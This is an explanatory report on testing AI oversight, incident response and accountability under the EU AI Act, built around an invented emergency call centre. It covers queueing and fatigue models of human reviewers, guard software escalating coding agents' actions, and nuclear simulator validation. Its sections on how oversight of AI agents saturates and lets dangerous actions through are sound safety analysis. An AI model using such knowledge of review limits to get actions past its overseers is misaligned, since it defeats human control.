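# Testing AI governance with real cases and simulations: oversight, incident response and accountability in high-risk deployments

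## What it means to test oversight, incident response and accountability

AI governance consists of the laws, standards and working practices that governments and organisations use to control how people build and use artificial intelligence. Where a mistake can cause someone to lose their health, income or liberty, lawmakers usually require people to watch the system, step in when it fails and answer for any harm. Testing AI governance means finding out whether those people can do what the rules assume they will do, in the time available and while doing their other work. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have run such tests for decades, but the practice is new in AI, and people still disagree about what should count as a test.

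A governance mechanism is a standing arrangement that gives named people the duty to detect, stop, report or answer for a system's failures, and the power to do so, without which the duty has little value. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (models with many uses, such as OpenAI's GPT series) covers both. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that companies providing such models must allocate four responsibilities for systemic risk: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. They must also give the people who hold these responsibilities staff, money, information and computing power.

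In an invented example, a city's emergency call centre often has more callers than call-takers. An AI system asks each waiting caller what has happened and ranks the queue by urgency. A duty supervisor watches the queue and can override the ranking of any call or switch the ranking off, so that call-takers go back to answering in order of arrival. One evening a woman describes her husband's heart attack as bad indigestion, and the system puts her near the bottom. The setting is realistic enough, since *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services*, from the European Emergency Number Association (EENA), describes fast-growing use of AI in the centres that answer emergency calls.

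Oversight means watching a system in use and intervening when its output or behaviour is wrong. The overseer is the person assigned to do this, here the duty supervisor. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) calls oversight effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe. The paper describes three ways to achieve this, each more demanding than the last. In a handover, the person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits, as when the supervisor runs the queue by hand after a crash. Error detection is harder because the system keeps running and looks normal while one caller is in the wrong place in the queue. Synergy means that person and machine together do better than either would alone. This also requires the supervisor to leave correct rankings unchanged, since every needless override pushes another caller back.

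Incident response means detecting, containing, reporting and recovering from a failure. Suppose the supervisor finds the woman's call and suspects that the system misreads a whole class of heart attacks. Someone has to switch the ranking off, look for other callers with the same problem, tell the manufacturer and the authorities (the law sets deadlines for some of these reports), and get the centre back to normal. The response works if the harm stops quickly and the failure does not recur, so reporting on time is not enough if the system is still misranking calls.

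Accountability is the duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. If the husband dies, an inquiry must be able to establish what happened, call to account the people who had real control over it, and ensure that its findings have consequences. Gaube and colleagues warn of oversight structures that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. A supervisor is in that position if her employer disciplines her for missing a call that was on her screen for four seconds. Blaming her does not give the next supervisor any more time to catch such a call.

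### On paper, in principle and in practice

People often fail to distinguish whether a governance mechanism exists on paper, whether it could work, and whether it does work given the time and workload of a difficult but ordinary day.

An auditor can confirm that the oversight mechanism exists on paper by reading the centre's rota, which names a supervisor for every shift, and its manual, which describes the override. Gaube and colleagues set out the conditions that determine whether the mechanism could work. The overseer must have the right information in time, notice the important detail in it and interpret that detail correctly. She also needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an action that is feasible in the circumstances. An assessor could check all these conditions on a quiet morning with one call on the screen.

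On New Year's Eve, sixty callers are waiting, an ambulance crew is on the radio, and a call-taker wants advice. The manual and the software have not changed, but load (the amount of work, alerts and competing tasks that reach the responsible people in a given time) has gone up. The time margin (the time left before harm occurs after people have detected and diagnosed the problem, decided what to do and acted) has shrunk.

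A system's accuracy is a poor guide to how much human review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's, so the first needed about a third more review.

People can also miss errors that they are in a good position to catch. The same paper reports a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent, an AI system that writes and changes software on its own. They felt confident but missed silent defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would have exposed the fault. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a comparable result from medicine, a randomised crossover study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments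 on MRI scans. Of the errors they made with AI assistance, 45.5% were attributable to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Because both studies were controlled, neither gives an error rate for routine work, but both are evidence against assuming that people will catch errors just because they can.

The harm that oversight is meant to prevent is usually too rare to count, so testers measure how well the overseer spots faulty items. Two common measures are the hit rate, the share of faulty items that the overseer flags, and the false-alarm rate, the share of sound items that she flags. Suppose the call-ranking system handles 200 calls and misplaces 10. The supervisor moves 30 calls, including 8 of the misplaced ones. Her hit rate is 8 out of 10, or 80%, and her false-alarm rate is 22 out of 190, or about 12%. Testers need both figures because a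 supervisor who flagged every call would have a perfect hit rate without separating the misplaced calls from the rest.

Such a measure needs to be reliable, so that it gives consistent results, and valid, so that it measures what it claims to measure. A hit rate measured in a quiet room might be highly reliable but do little to predict performance on New Year's Eve, which would make it a measure with little validity for that purpose.

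### High-risk systems and Article 14

The best-known legal requirement for human oversight is in the EU's AI Act of 2024, which applies it to "high-risk" systems. Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) describes two ways a system can qualify. The first is to be a product, or a safety component of a product, that is covered by the EU product-safety laws listed in the Act's Annex I and needs an outside assessment. The second is to serve a use listed in Annex III, unless the system poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and the courts. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a European Commission estimate that 5 to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

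The list clearly covers the invented call centre. Point 5(d), as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* page, includes systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls or set priorities for sending out police, firefighters or medical aid. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives a closely matching example of a system that picks out life-threatening emergencies among calls waiting in a queue and alerts the call-taker. The Commission treats this system as high-risk even though a human makes the decision. Point 5(d) does not cover software that merely transcribes calls and highlights keywords, or an AI-driven simulator for training first responders. These examples come from non-binding draft guidelines of May 2026, but the wording of point 5(d) leaves little doubt that it covers a system that ranks calls. Having a supervisor would not exempt the centre, since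 Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026) notes that, under the draft, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk.

Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee such a system while it is in use, with measures that match its risks, autonomy and context. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page lists five things that overseers must be in a position to do:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and spot anomalies
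- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe halt, with a stop button or a similar procedure

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* stresses that the human has to be able to override the system, so merely being present is not enough.

The Act divides oversight duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider must design the system so that oversight is possible, and Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Laux and Ruschemeier find a mismatch in this division, because the provider has the duty to enable awareness of automation bias but the bias arises at the deployer, where the overseers work. The software company can put a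 warning in the call centre's manual, but it doesn't control how long the supervisor's shift is or how many screens she watches. Laux and Ruschemeier also question whether awareness is the right target, and ask whether the law should regulate the risk of the bias directly.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them shortly before that date. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, including the call-ranking system, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products covered by Annex I.

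One reason for the delay was a shortage of harmonised standards, technical specifications that companies can follow to be legally presumed compliant. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. Companies therefore have no official figure for how good their overseers must be. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* argues that until late 2027, contracts between companies will determine whether the human fallback is real, if anything does.

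### Checklists and experiments

In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) expect compliance testing for effective oversight to develop somewhere between the extremes of checklists and empirical tests of the overseers themselves.

An auditor using a checklist confirms a series of statements. Langer and colleagues give examples: someone has made the overseer aware of the tendency to overtrust AI, the overseer has had adequate training, and there is a stop button. This approach has more merit than its reputation suggests. It is cheap, and auditors already work this way with other products. It also tells companies in advance what they have to do, which matters most to small businesses without a compliance department. Langer and colleagues fear that legal uncertainty could keep such businesses from using AI. Fixed criteria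 also make it harder to defend an existing arrangement in hindsight as the "best possible" one. Some items can reveal a problem without an experiment, such as when the call centre has no way to switch the ranking off.

Passing a checklist does not show that oversight works. The call centre could satisfy every sample item while its supervisor misses half the misplaced calls. Adding items would not easily fix this, because one could keep adding them indefinitely, specifying the overseer's skills, the maximum length of a shift and so on.

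Proposals for checking compliance tend to favour reviewing documentation over empirical testing. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) translates the Act's requirements into concrete checks and labels each one a control (a check on processes and documentation) or a test (an empirical evaluation). Five of the seven checks for technical robustness are tests. All seven for human oversight are controls, including the one that assesses whether operators are able to supervise the system and intervene when necessary. Buscemi and colleagues do not present their mapping as exhaustive, and they regard controls and tests as complementary. However, an auditor who followed only this mapping would test the system's robustness without testing whether its operators can supervise it.

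Langer and colleagues describe empirical tests in which oversight staff monitor a system for a set period while researchers record whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when they should, and override correctly. Researchers can also compare designs, such as different ways of explaining the system's output, to see which helps most. This approach directly tests whether oversight is effective, as the law requires it to be. A call centre that measures how often its supervisors catch bad outputs learns something that training certificates can't show, and it can find out whether a new screen layout improves or worsens their performance.

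Testing human oversight is also expensive. Somebody with a background in psychology or human-computer interaction has to design the study and interpret it, and a reliable conclusion may take several studies. The results may not apply to other systems. Watching an autonomous vehicle takes sustained vigilance, while overseeing a hiring tool takes ethical judgement, so success at one is weak evidence about the other. Results can also go out of date, since a software update or a change of staff may call for a new test. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that thoroughly testing AI agents that carry out long chains of actions costs more than most deployers can afford. That claim is about testing the agents, but a realistic test of their overseers has to run the agent too, and pay for the people as well. The paper concludes that agents need human supervision in real time, which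 would mean that the systems that are hardest to test also depend most on their overseers.

Under both approaches, scoring an overseer also requires knowing which outputs were wrong, and sometimes nobody knows. Fairness has several definitions, and no system can satisfy them all at once, so two competent assessors could disagree about whether a hiring decision needed an override. Laux and Ruschemeier make the same point about proving automation bias, which requires knowing what the unbiased decision would have been. The call centre is easier to assess than most cases because hospital records will usually show how ill a caller was, although it is harder to reconstruct what the supervisor could have known at the time.

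Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and adding an empirical test where the checklist gives no sufficiently clear result. This would save money, and surely not every deployment needs a laboratory study. But the trigger looks wrong, or at least incomplete, because the dangerous case is a checklist result that is clear but mistaken. For example, a supervisor who is trained and well informed could pass the checklist yet accept almost everything the system proposes, and nobody would run the empirical test. Deciding whether to test based on the severity of the possible harm, or testing a random sample of deployments that passed the checklist, would catch some of these cases.

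### Ways of testing, from models to real incidents

There are several ways to learn whether a mechanism works that are more realistic than a checklist but don't require a disaster. The table lists them from least to most realistic.

| Method | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Computer model: software that simulates the calls, the delays and the staff | The load at which the arrangement must fail, even if everyone performs as assumed | How real people behave, since the modeller has to assume it |
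| Tabletop exercise: a facilitated discussion in which participants say how they would respond to a scenario | Holes in the plan, such as two managers who each expect the other to phone the manufacturer | Whether anyone would manage it in time |
| Simulator trial: the people who do the job handle staged failures on a working replica of the system | Whether they notice a failure, and how fast, under a load that the testers choose | How they behave on an ordinary shift, when they do not expect a test |
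| Operations-based exercise: a drill in which people carry out the response with their real tools and contacts | Whether passwords, phone numbers and switches work | Whether anyone would have noticed the failure without the drill |
| Planted errors in live work: known faults that testers put into an overseer's work to see whether she catches them | The hit rate under everyday conditions | How she handles faults that nobody thought to plant |
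| Real incident, studied with a case-based test: a reconstruction that asks whether each mechanism did what it was meant to do, and when | How the whole arrangement performed with real stakes, including who answered for the harm | How often it would perform that way again |

More realistic tests give testers less control. In a simulator, they can give twenty supervisors the same misplaced call at the same moment to compare their responses. A real incident happens once, to whoever is on duty, and investigators hear about it because it went badly enough to attract attention. Errors that supervisors caught may leave no record, so a collection of incidents can make oversight look worse than it is. Planted errors avoid this bias but can be dangerous. In an emergency call centre, testers would have to withdraw a fictitious heart attack before it delayed the response to a real one.

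## Time limits, workload and computer models

Computer models rank last in the table for realism, but they are cheap, and some can be worked out by hand. They can rule out an arrangement before anyone builds a simulator or runs a drill. If a model shows that the responsible people would finish too late even without making a mistake, better training will not fix the arrangement.

### The time margin

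The time margin is a subtraction:

time margin = time available − (detection + diagnosis + authorisation + action)

Detection lasts from the failure until somebody notices it, and diagnosis lasts from then until that person knows what is wrong. Authorisation is the time needed to make a decision and get any permission it requires, and action is the time needed to carry it out. If these four stages together take longer than the time between the failure and the harm, the harm occurs before the response is complete.

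Suppose the city in the invented example wants an ambulance at the door within 30 minutes of a call about a heart attack, and that dispatch and driving take 15. That leaves 15 minutes to correct a wrong ranking. The supervisor opens the woman's call after 9 minutes, recognises the symptoms in 1 minute, decides on her own authority and takes 1 more minute to move the call to the top, with 4 minutes to spare. If the centre's rules oblige her to get a doctor's agreement first, and the doctor takes 6 minutes to answer the phone, she moves the call 2 minutes too late. An auditor who read the rota and the manual would find human oversight in both cases. Letting her decide alone saves 6 minutes, whereas a better screen could save at most the 1 minute she spends recognising the symptoms.

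Nuclear power engineers used a similar subtraction to decide whether a person should carry out a safety action. *Collection and Analysis of Training Simulator Data* (Krois and Haas, 1985) describes how the American N660 standard handled these actions in a power plant. The designer starts with the time within which the safety function must be complete and subtracts the time that the equipment and the physical process need, which gives the longest permissible delay before the safety system starts. The designer then subtracts the time between the start of the event and the first alarm in the control room. The remainder is the time the operator has to act, and the designer uses it to decide how far to automate the action. With invented figures, if the function must be complete within 20 minutes, the pumps need 8 and the alarm sounds after 2, the operator has 10 minutes.

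The standard allowed operators more time for rare and severe events, on the theory that they would first have to get over the shock. Krois and Haas report that reaction times in simulator exercises did not seem to depend on severity. This is weak evidence against the theory, since operators in a training simulator expect emergencies, but it shows the risk of estimating the terms of the sum by intuition.

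The nuclear method needs changes before it can be applied to AI oversight. In N660, the operator's time starts when an alarm sounds, so the equipment detects the problem. No alarm sounds when the call-ranking system puts a heart attack near the bottom of the queue, so the supervisor has to notice the error herself. Automating the action, the nuclear remedy for a short margin, is also awkward when the supervisor is there to catch the automation's mistakes. A centre with a negative margin would have to add staff, give the supervisor more authority, find a fallback that is safe without her, or stop using the system for that decision.

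### A queue with one reviewer

How soon the supervisor opens a call depends on how many others are waiting for her. Suppose the system now flags the rankings it is least certain of, and she reviews the flagged calls in order of arrival. She can review 30 an hour, or one every 2 minutes on average. Queueing theory writes μ (mu) for this rate and λ (lambda) for the number of flagged calls that arrive per hour. As long as λ is smaller than μ, the mean time from a call's arrival in her queue to the end of her review is

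mean time to clearance = 1/(μ − λ)

and the share of calls that take longer than a time t is

share later than t = exp(−(μ − λ)t)

At 24 arrivals an hour, μ − λ is 6, so the mean time to clearance is one sixth of an hour, or 10 minutes. The share of calls that miss a limit of 15 minutes (0.25 hours) is exp(−6 × 0.25), or 22%. Increasing arrivals by a sixth, to 28 an hour, reduces μ − λ to 2 and triples the mean time to 30 minutes. The share of calls that miss the limit rises to exp(−2 × 0.25), or 61%.

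| Flagged calls per hour | Mean time to clearance | Share taking over 15 minutes | Mean number of calls with the supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4 minutes | 2% | 1 |
| 20 | 6 minutes | 8% | 2 |
| 24 | 10 minutes | 22% | 4 |
| 28 | 30 minutes | 61% | 14 |
| 29 | 60 minutes | 78% | 29 |

The last column comes from Little's law, which states that the mean number of items in a system equals the arrival rate multiplied by the mean time an item spends there.

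The times rise so steeply because the supervisor can't use the minutes when no calls come in to handle four that arrive together later. At 24 calls an hour she is idle for a fifth of her shift. A manager who fills that time with other work makes the queue longer.

Averages can also hide calls that exceed the time limit. At 24 calls an hour, the mean clearance time is 10 minutes, which is 5 minutes under the limit, yet more than one call in five exceeds it. A tester should therefore compare the limit with the whole distribution of clearance times.

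The formulas make assumptions that no real call centre fully meets. They assume that calls arrive at random and independently of one another, at a constant average rate, and that review times follow an exponential distribution, in which most are short and a few are very long. They also assume a single reviewer who never leaves her desk or changes pace, and a queue that has run long enough to reach a steady state, meaning that its averages have stopped changing.

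The mean time depends heavily on the assumptions. If every review took exactly 2 minutes, the mean at 28 calls an hour would be 16 minutes instead of 30. With a second supervisor working from the same queue, it would be under 3. Delays would be longer if twenty people rang about the same motorway crash, because their calls wouldn't arrive independently. The 30-minute figure also assumes a steady state. Starting from an empty queue, the averages at 28 calls an hour would take more than a day to settle, so the figure is too pessimistic for an evening rush. But if 40 flagged calls an hour arrive for two hours, the supervisor falls 20 calls behind, and if the rate then drops to 24 an hour, she needs more than three hours to catch up. The simple formulas are useful for comparing staffing levels but forecast a particular night poorly.

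### Rules based on reviewers' capacity

*SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, applies the same theory to Article 14, with any number of reviewers. An agent escalates an action when it pauses and asks a person for approval. The framework treats escalation as ineffective if the expected wait is longer than the time in which someone could still reverse the action. The organisation then has to add reviewers, escalate less, block that kind of action, or treat unanswered requests as refused. Organisations should therefore decide how many reviewers to employ when they write the rule for when to escalate.

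A test based only on the mean wait is too lenient. In the call centre at 24 flagged calls an hour, the mean wait before the supervisor opens a call is 8 minutes, well within the 15-minute limit, but about 18% of calls wait longer than the limit. *SARC* covers late cases by requiring automatic refusal whenever no reviewer can respond in time. This works if refusing is harmless, as when a coding agent has to wait until morning to delete a database. Emergency calls have no harmless refusal, because every caller must be given some place in the queue.

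*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes a cap on the work that reaches reviewers. Software measures and routes submissions without judging their content, and people receive only as many as they have capacity to review. The cap protects the quality of review but doesn't prevent a backlog. If the load admitted to the queue exceeds capacity on average, the backlog and the delay grow without limit. The paper also shows that if demand rises at a steady percentage rate and capacity does not, the share of demand that the institution admits has to fall towards zero to keep the backlog bounded. For example, if reviewers could just manage all the demand at first, and it then grew by 50% a year while their capacity stayed the same, they could review about 13% of it after five years.

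*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) examines failures in systems of interacting AI agents, including oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene. An organisation could watch for saturation by recording how long the oldest item has been in the review queue and how many approvals each reviewer gives per hour. It makes sense to track both, since a reviewer who approves everything unread can keep waiting times short.

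Giving reviewers AI for their own work may not relieve them. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a team that either completes tasks itself or checks answers generated by AI, and finds conditions under which AI cuts the mean human time per task but makes tasks wait longer. This can happen when the time per task becomes more variable. Suppose a task takes exactly 2 minutes by hand. With AI, nine tasks in ten take 1 minute to check, but one in ten contains an error and takes 10 minutes. The mean falls to 1.9 minutes. But if 24 tasks arrive at random each hour, the standard formula for a single-server queue gives a mean wait of 4 minutes by hand and about 9 minutes with AI, because other tasks have to wait behind the slow ones.

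Errors missed during checking also come back later as new work. *Queue & AI* concludes that AI can rescue an overloaded team only if checking and expected rework together take less time than doing the task by hand. An organisation that counts only the checking time may therefore believe it has spare capacity when it has none.

### Reviewers who tire

All of these queue models assume that a reviewer performs as well at the end of a shift as at the beginning. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026), which also models an escalation queue, lists the assumption of perfect and constant human review among its limitations. It suggests letting reviewers' speed or accuracy fall as the backlog grows, so that escalating too much would cause mistakes as well as delay.

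Earlier work on "learning to defer", in which a system learns which cases to handle itself and which to pass to a person, mostly assumed an expert with a fixed error rate. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026), whose method is called FALCON, instead simulates a person whose performance changes with the work done so far. Performance improves as the person warms up, peaks, then declines along an S-shaped curve towards a floor. Only cases passed to the person add to the fatigue. The shapes of the rise and decline come from the psychology literature.

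*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) applies the idea to approving coding agents' actions. Software called a guard scores the risk of each proposed action from 0 to 100, lets low-scoring actions run and escalates the others to a reviewer. The test set contains 125 actions that Turan labelled by hand: 42 safe, 52 needing approval and 31 that the guard should block. Many are deliberately hard to judge. A dangerous action can get through if the guard doesn't escalate it or if a tired reviewer approves it.

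The simulated reviewer's reliability after ℓ reviews is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further one, and stays at 20% from the 65th onwards. Turan varied the risk score at which the guard escalates and counted the dangerous actions that passed. The best result came from escalating 64% of all actions, when 42% of the dangerous ones got through. When the guard escalated everything, 57% did. At a capacity of 50 the figures were lower, at 22% and 39%, and the best escalation rate rose to 72%.

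This fatigue curve is an assumption. Other researchers have measured lapses of attention in people, but Turan did not fit the formula to any reviewer and says that the result follows from the model. A rough calculation suggests that the formula accounts for most of the simulated miss rate. If the guard escalates all 125 actions, the reviewer handles the first 25 perfectly, gets steadily worse over the next 40 and misses four out of five dangerous actions among the last 60. If the dangerous actions are spread evenly, the reviewer misses about 52% of them, close to the 57% in the simulation.

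The advice to escalate less also depends on the model's assumption that one reviewer works alone and without breaks. By the same formula, five fresh reviewers with a capacity of 25 each could check all 125 actions and miss nothing. Real people make mistakes even when fresh, but the simulation still supports hiring or rotating reviewers at least as well as it supports letting more actions through unchecked.

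The simulation shows that if reviewers tire fast enough, escalating every case can be less safe than escalating a well-chosen part. Finding out whether they tire that fast requires evidence from real people. The two fatigue curves also differ for light workloads. Turan's reviewer performs best on the first case, while FALCON's needs to warm up, so a centre that sent its supervisor very few calls would look safe under Turan's assumption and slightly risky under FALCON's.

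Nuclear researchers took the opposite approach and collected data on operators first. Krois and Haas describe a computer model called OPPS, which predicted how likely operators were to complete a safety action correctly within a given time. It drew on response times from simulators, records of real plant events and analyses of each task. They regarded it as only a first attempt, and the plant records were poor, with times often rounded to the nearest minute and written down afterwards. Still, anyone who doubted the model could check the measurements behind it.

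### Simulating regulators and firms

The rules in a queue model are fixed, but researchers also simulate the institutions that make the rules and the firms that respond to them. In an agent-based model, many software actors follow simple instructions and affect one another. For example, firms might choose the cheapest way to comply while a regulator inspects the worst performers. A system dynamics model uses equations for quantities that build up and feed back, such as a backlog of inspections. In the newest kind of model, a language model receives a description of each actor and generates that actor's actions.

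*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) argues that regulators should use such simulations before they introduce a rule. Firms adapt to regulation, so a rule can move harm elsewhere instead of removing it. They might split up a product to stay below a legal threshold, or pass the risk on to their customers. Paz concedes that the models are too simple to predict what will happen, but values them for exposing unintended consequences.

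Suppose a regulator requires call centres to review every flagged call within 15 minutes. A centre that can't afford a second supervisor asks its supplier to make the system flag fewer calls. The centre now meets the rule, but more calls about heart attacks wait unflagged near the bottom of the queue. A simulation could reveal this problem before the rule takes effect.

The simulation could do so, however, only if the modeller had allowed suppliers to change the number of flags, which would mean she already had the main idea. Otherwise, it would show the rule working well. This is the objection that a simulation's results reflect the assumptions built into it.

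Taken literally, the objection would count against all mathematics. Working out what assumptions imply can be informative even when they contain the answer. Nobody puts the tripling from 10 to 30 minutes into the queue formula, and most people would not guess it from the assumptions. The objection has more force when the surprising result is an instruction that the modeller gave to an actor. It is stronger still with language models, because many of the assumptions lie in the training data, where nobody can read them off. According to *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026), a review of 35 studies with such simulated actors found that 15 checked the simulated behaviour only by whether it looked reasonable.

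### GPS-Bench and the historical record

GPS-Bench compares simulated AI policy with what happened. It contains 1,233 laws, policies and other instruments, and human annotators coded 679 policy cases from cited evidence. A language model has to predict whether each measure passes, which of 34 kinds of actor it affects, and whether each affected actor gains or loses. Models can be trained on examples from before 2024 and are tested on measures from 2024 onwards.

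Le and colleagues found that simulating the actors separately made the predictions less accurate. They compared a single request to the model, covering the whole measure and all the actors, with requests that had the model answer for one actor at a time, with or without messages between the actors. They scored the predictions of gain and loss with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives both outcomes equal weight. Always guessing the more common outcome scored 0.39. The single request scored 0.77, while separate actors scored 0.65 without messages and 0.70 after three rounds of them. This is probably because gains and losses are relative. A rule that restricts platforms may help their competitors, and the model lacks that context when it considers one actor alone.

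The language model was also little or no better than a simple baseline at predicting whether a measure would pass. A rule based only on the jurisdiction had a balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on adopted and failed measures) of 0.86. The model scored 0.80 from the text of the bill and 0.89 when it also had the events leading up to it. Without the baseline, readers might have taken the 0.80 as evidence that the model understood politics.

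One of the case studies illustrates the objection about assumptions. Le and colleagues simulated 13 actors responding to the October 2022 American controls on chip exports to China. The actors formed 77 coalitions, none of which included both American and Chinese actors. When the instructions required each actor to include a rival, 37 of 72 coalitions included both. The researchers attribute the difference to the instruction.

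Two small tests in the paper's appendices come closer to testing whether oversight works. The first comes from an earlier version of the system, and the researchers do not claim it as a benchmark result. They wrote seven scenarios in which a governance measure fails and labelled the link that breaks in each, such as verification (nobody can check compliance) or timeliness (the response comes too late). A language model then played three roles over two rounds: a developer told to deploy fast while appearing compliant, a regulator told to prevent harm using only the powers that the measure granted, and a third actor that varied, such as a subcontractor or a rival state. None of the prompts contained the label. In a separate request, the researchers asked the model to read the transcript and name the link that failed.

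The simulation's result matched the labelled link in four of the seven scenarios, and in five when a different model read the transcripts. With so few cases, the 95% confidence intervals run from 25% to 84% and from 36% to 92%, and Le and colleagues call the test a plausibility check. Even seven out of seven would have shown only that the simulation matched the views of the people who built it. The incentives in the prompts also affect the result. If a prompt describes a developer who wants to look compliant without slowing down, it is unsurprising that compliance breaks down.

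The other test used the findings of official inquiries as an outside standard. It covered 11 real failures, including the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the Fukushima accident and Robodebt, Australia's automated system for recovering welfare debts. The researchers treated the failed link named by each inquiry as the correct answer. A language model that received only a neutral account of the facts gave the same answer in 8 of the 11 cases. The researchers had labelled eight of the cases themselves, and their labels matched the inquiry's answer in four.

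The model's lead over the researchers is smaller than it looks. On the eight cases that both assessed, the model was right five times and the researchers four. Its other three correct answers were about scandals involving automated systems, and the answer to all three was verification. These events are also famous, so the model could have learned the inquiries' conclusions in training even though the prompt left them out. The test suggests that a language model can often classify a failure from a summary of the facts, which might help investigators. Most importantly, though, it involved no simulated actors, so it provides no evidence that simulated regulators and firms behave like real ones.

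### What would answer the objection

A convincing validation would have a simulation predict events that its builders could not have known about and that were not in its language model's training data. Past events are difficult to use for this. Le and colleagues asked several models directly about six outcomes from 2023 or later, and every model correctly reported at least one. Even the model they chose for its early training cutoff, September 2021, reported four. They also found too few bills that had clearly failed after the models' cutoffs, since a bill counts as failed only when the legislature's term ends. They have therefore recorded 68 dated predictions about pending measures, which they can score after the current US Congress adjourns on 3 January 2027.

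Predictions about unintended consequences need the same treatment. A simulation that generates fifty possible side effects will probably include the one that occurs, so the modeller should commit to a list in advance and report its false-alarm rate as well as its hit rate. She should also vary the instructions and incentives to see which consequences still appear, and compare the list with one that a few experienced inspectors could write in an afternoon. If the inspectors' list is as accurate, the simulation has added little.

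Any call centre that keeps logs could validate the queue models. It could estimate arrival rates and review times from the first half of the year, predict what share of flagged calls will take longer than 15 minutes in the second half, and compare the prediction with the logs. A fatigue curve needs the same kind of check, using records of how accuracy changes over a shift. Models that simulate firms will take longer to check, because the EU's duties for Annex III systems do not start until 2 December 2027. A modeller who expects suppliers to respond by flagging fewer calls could publish a numerical prediction before then.

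## Simulator trials in nuclear control rooms, cockpits and medical devices

In a simulator trial, testers can measure how soon a supervisor recognises a misplaced call, which modellers have to assume in a queue model. The result depends on who takes part, which failures the testers stage and what counts as success. The nuclear industry has detailed rules for all three.

### Integrated system validation

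Integrated system validation is the nuclear industry's test of equipment, software and crew together. Operators take a simulated plant through a series of events while assessors check whether the three together keep the plant safe. *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2012) sets out the criteria that US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff use to review a company's validation plans and results.

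In *Integrated System Validation*, a 1997 report for the NRC, O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues argued that showing that components are reliable is not enough to validate a complex system, as engineers used to assume, because the system's performance depends on how its parts work together. For example, an alarm list and a pump control can each work perfectly while the crew lose a minute switching between the two screens.

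Before the trial, the company carries out two cheaper checks. It first confirms that the control room has every alarm, display and control the operators' tasks require, then compares the design with guidelines on human abilities and limits. It fixes the significant problems before any crew enters the simulator. The people who run the trial may work for the same company, but they must never have been on the design team.

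Langer and colleagues suggested running an empirical test of AI oversight only where a checklist gives no clear result. Nuclear practice is stricter, because a new control room needs the trial even if it passes both checks. A company modifying an existing plant may skip the trial if the change has little or no effect on workload and the likelihood of error, but a checklist result may not reveal how large that effect is.

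### Choosing the scenarios

No trial can cover everything that might happen in a plant, so the company tests a sample of situations. The NRC wants the sample to vary both the condition of the plant, from start-up to a major accident, and the tasks people perform, including watching an automatic system that matters for safety. It should also vary the circumstances that make people perform badly, such as heavy workload, a sudden surge of signals after a quiet period, night shifts, noise and poor lighting. Some scenarios should deliberately provoke errors to show whether a crew can recover from them.

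Other scenarios should take the crew beyond the written procedures. In one, a tube ruptures in a steam generator, and the radiation monitors that would normally reveal the leak have failed. Pressures and water levels change slightly, but this could have other causes. No procedure matches what the operators see, so they have to infer the rupture from their understanding of the plant.

A company that wants to pass has an incentive to choose easy scenarios. The NRC therefore warns against relying too heavily on events where only good outcomes are expected, events that are easy to run on a simulator, and familiar "textbook" accidents. An AI supplier could make the same mistake by testing overseers only on errors that its developers already know how to spot.

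Testers write each scenario in enough detail to repeat it. The script specifies the state of the plant, what the crew would know from the previous shift, when each failure occurs, how many people are on duty and when the session ends. It also contains answers for the testers who play the people the crew talks to by phone. If one of these testers gave the first crew a useful hint and the second crew a vague reply, the two crews' response times would not be comparable.

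### Crews and equipment

The simulator has to reproduce more than the controls a scenario needs, because neighbouring displays can affect how operators find the right one. It should also match the real control room's noise and its delays in showing information. By this standard, a replica call centre with silent phones and a screen showing only the relevant calls would be a poor testbed.

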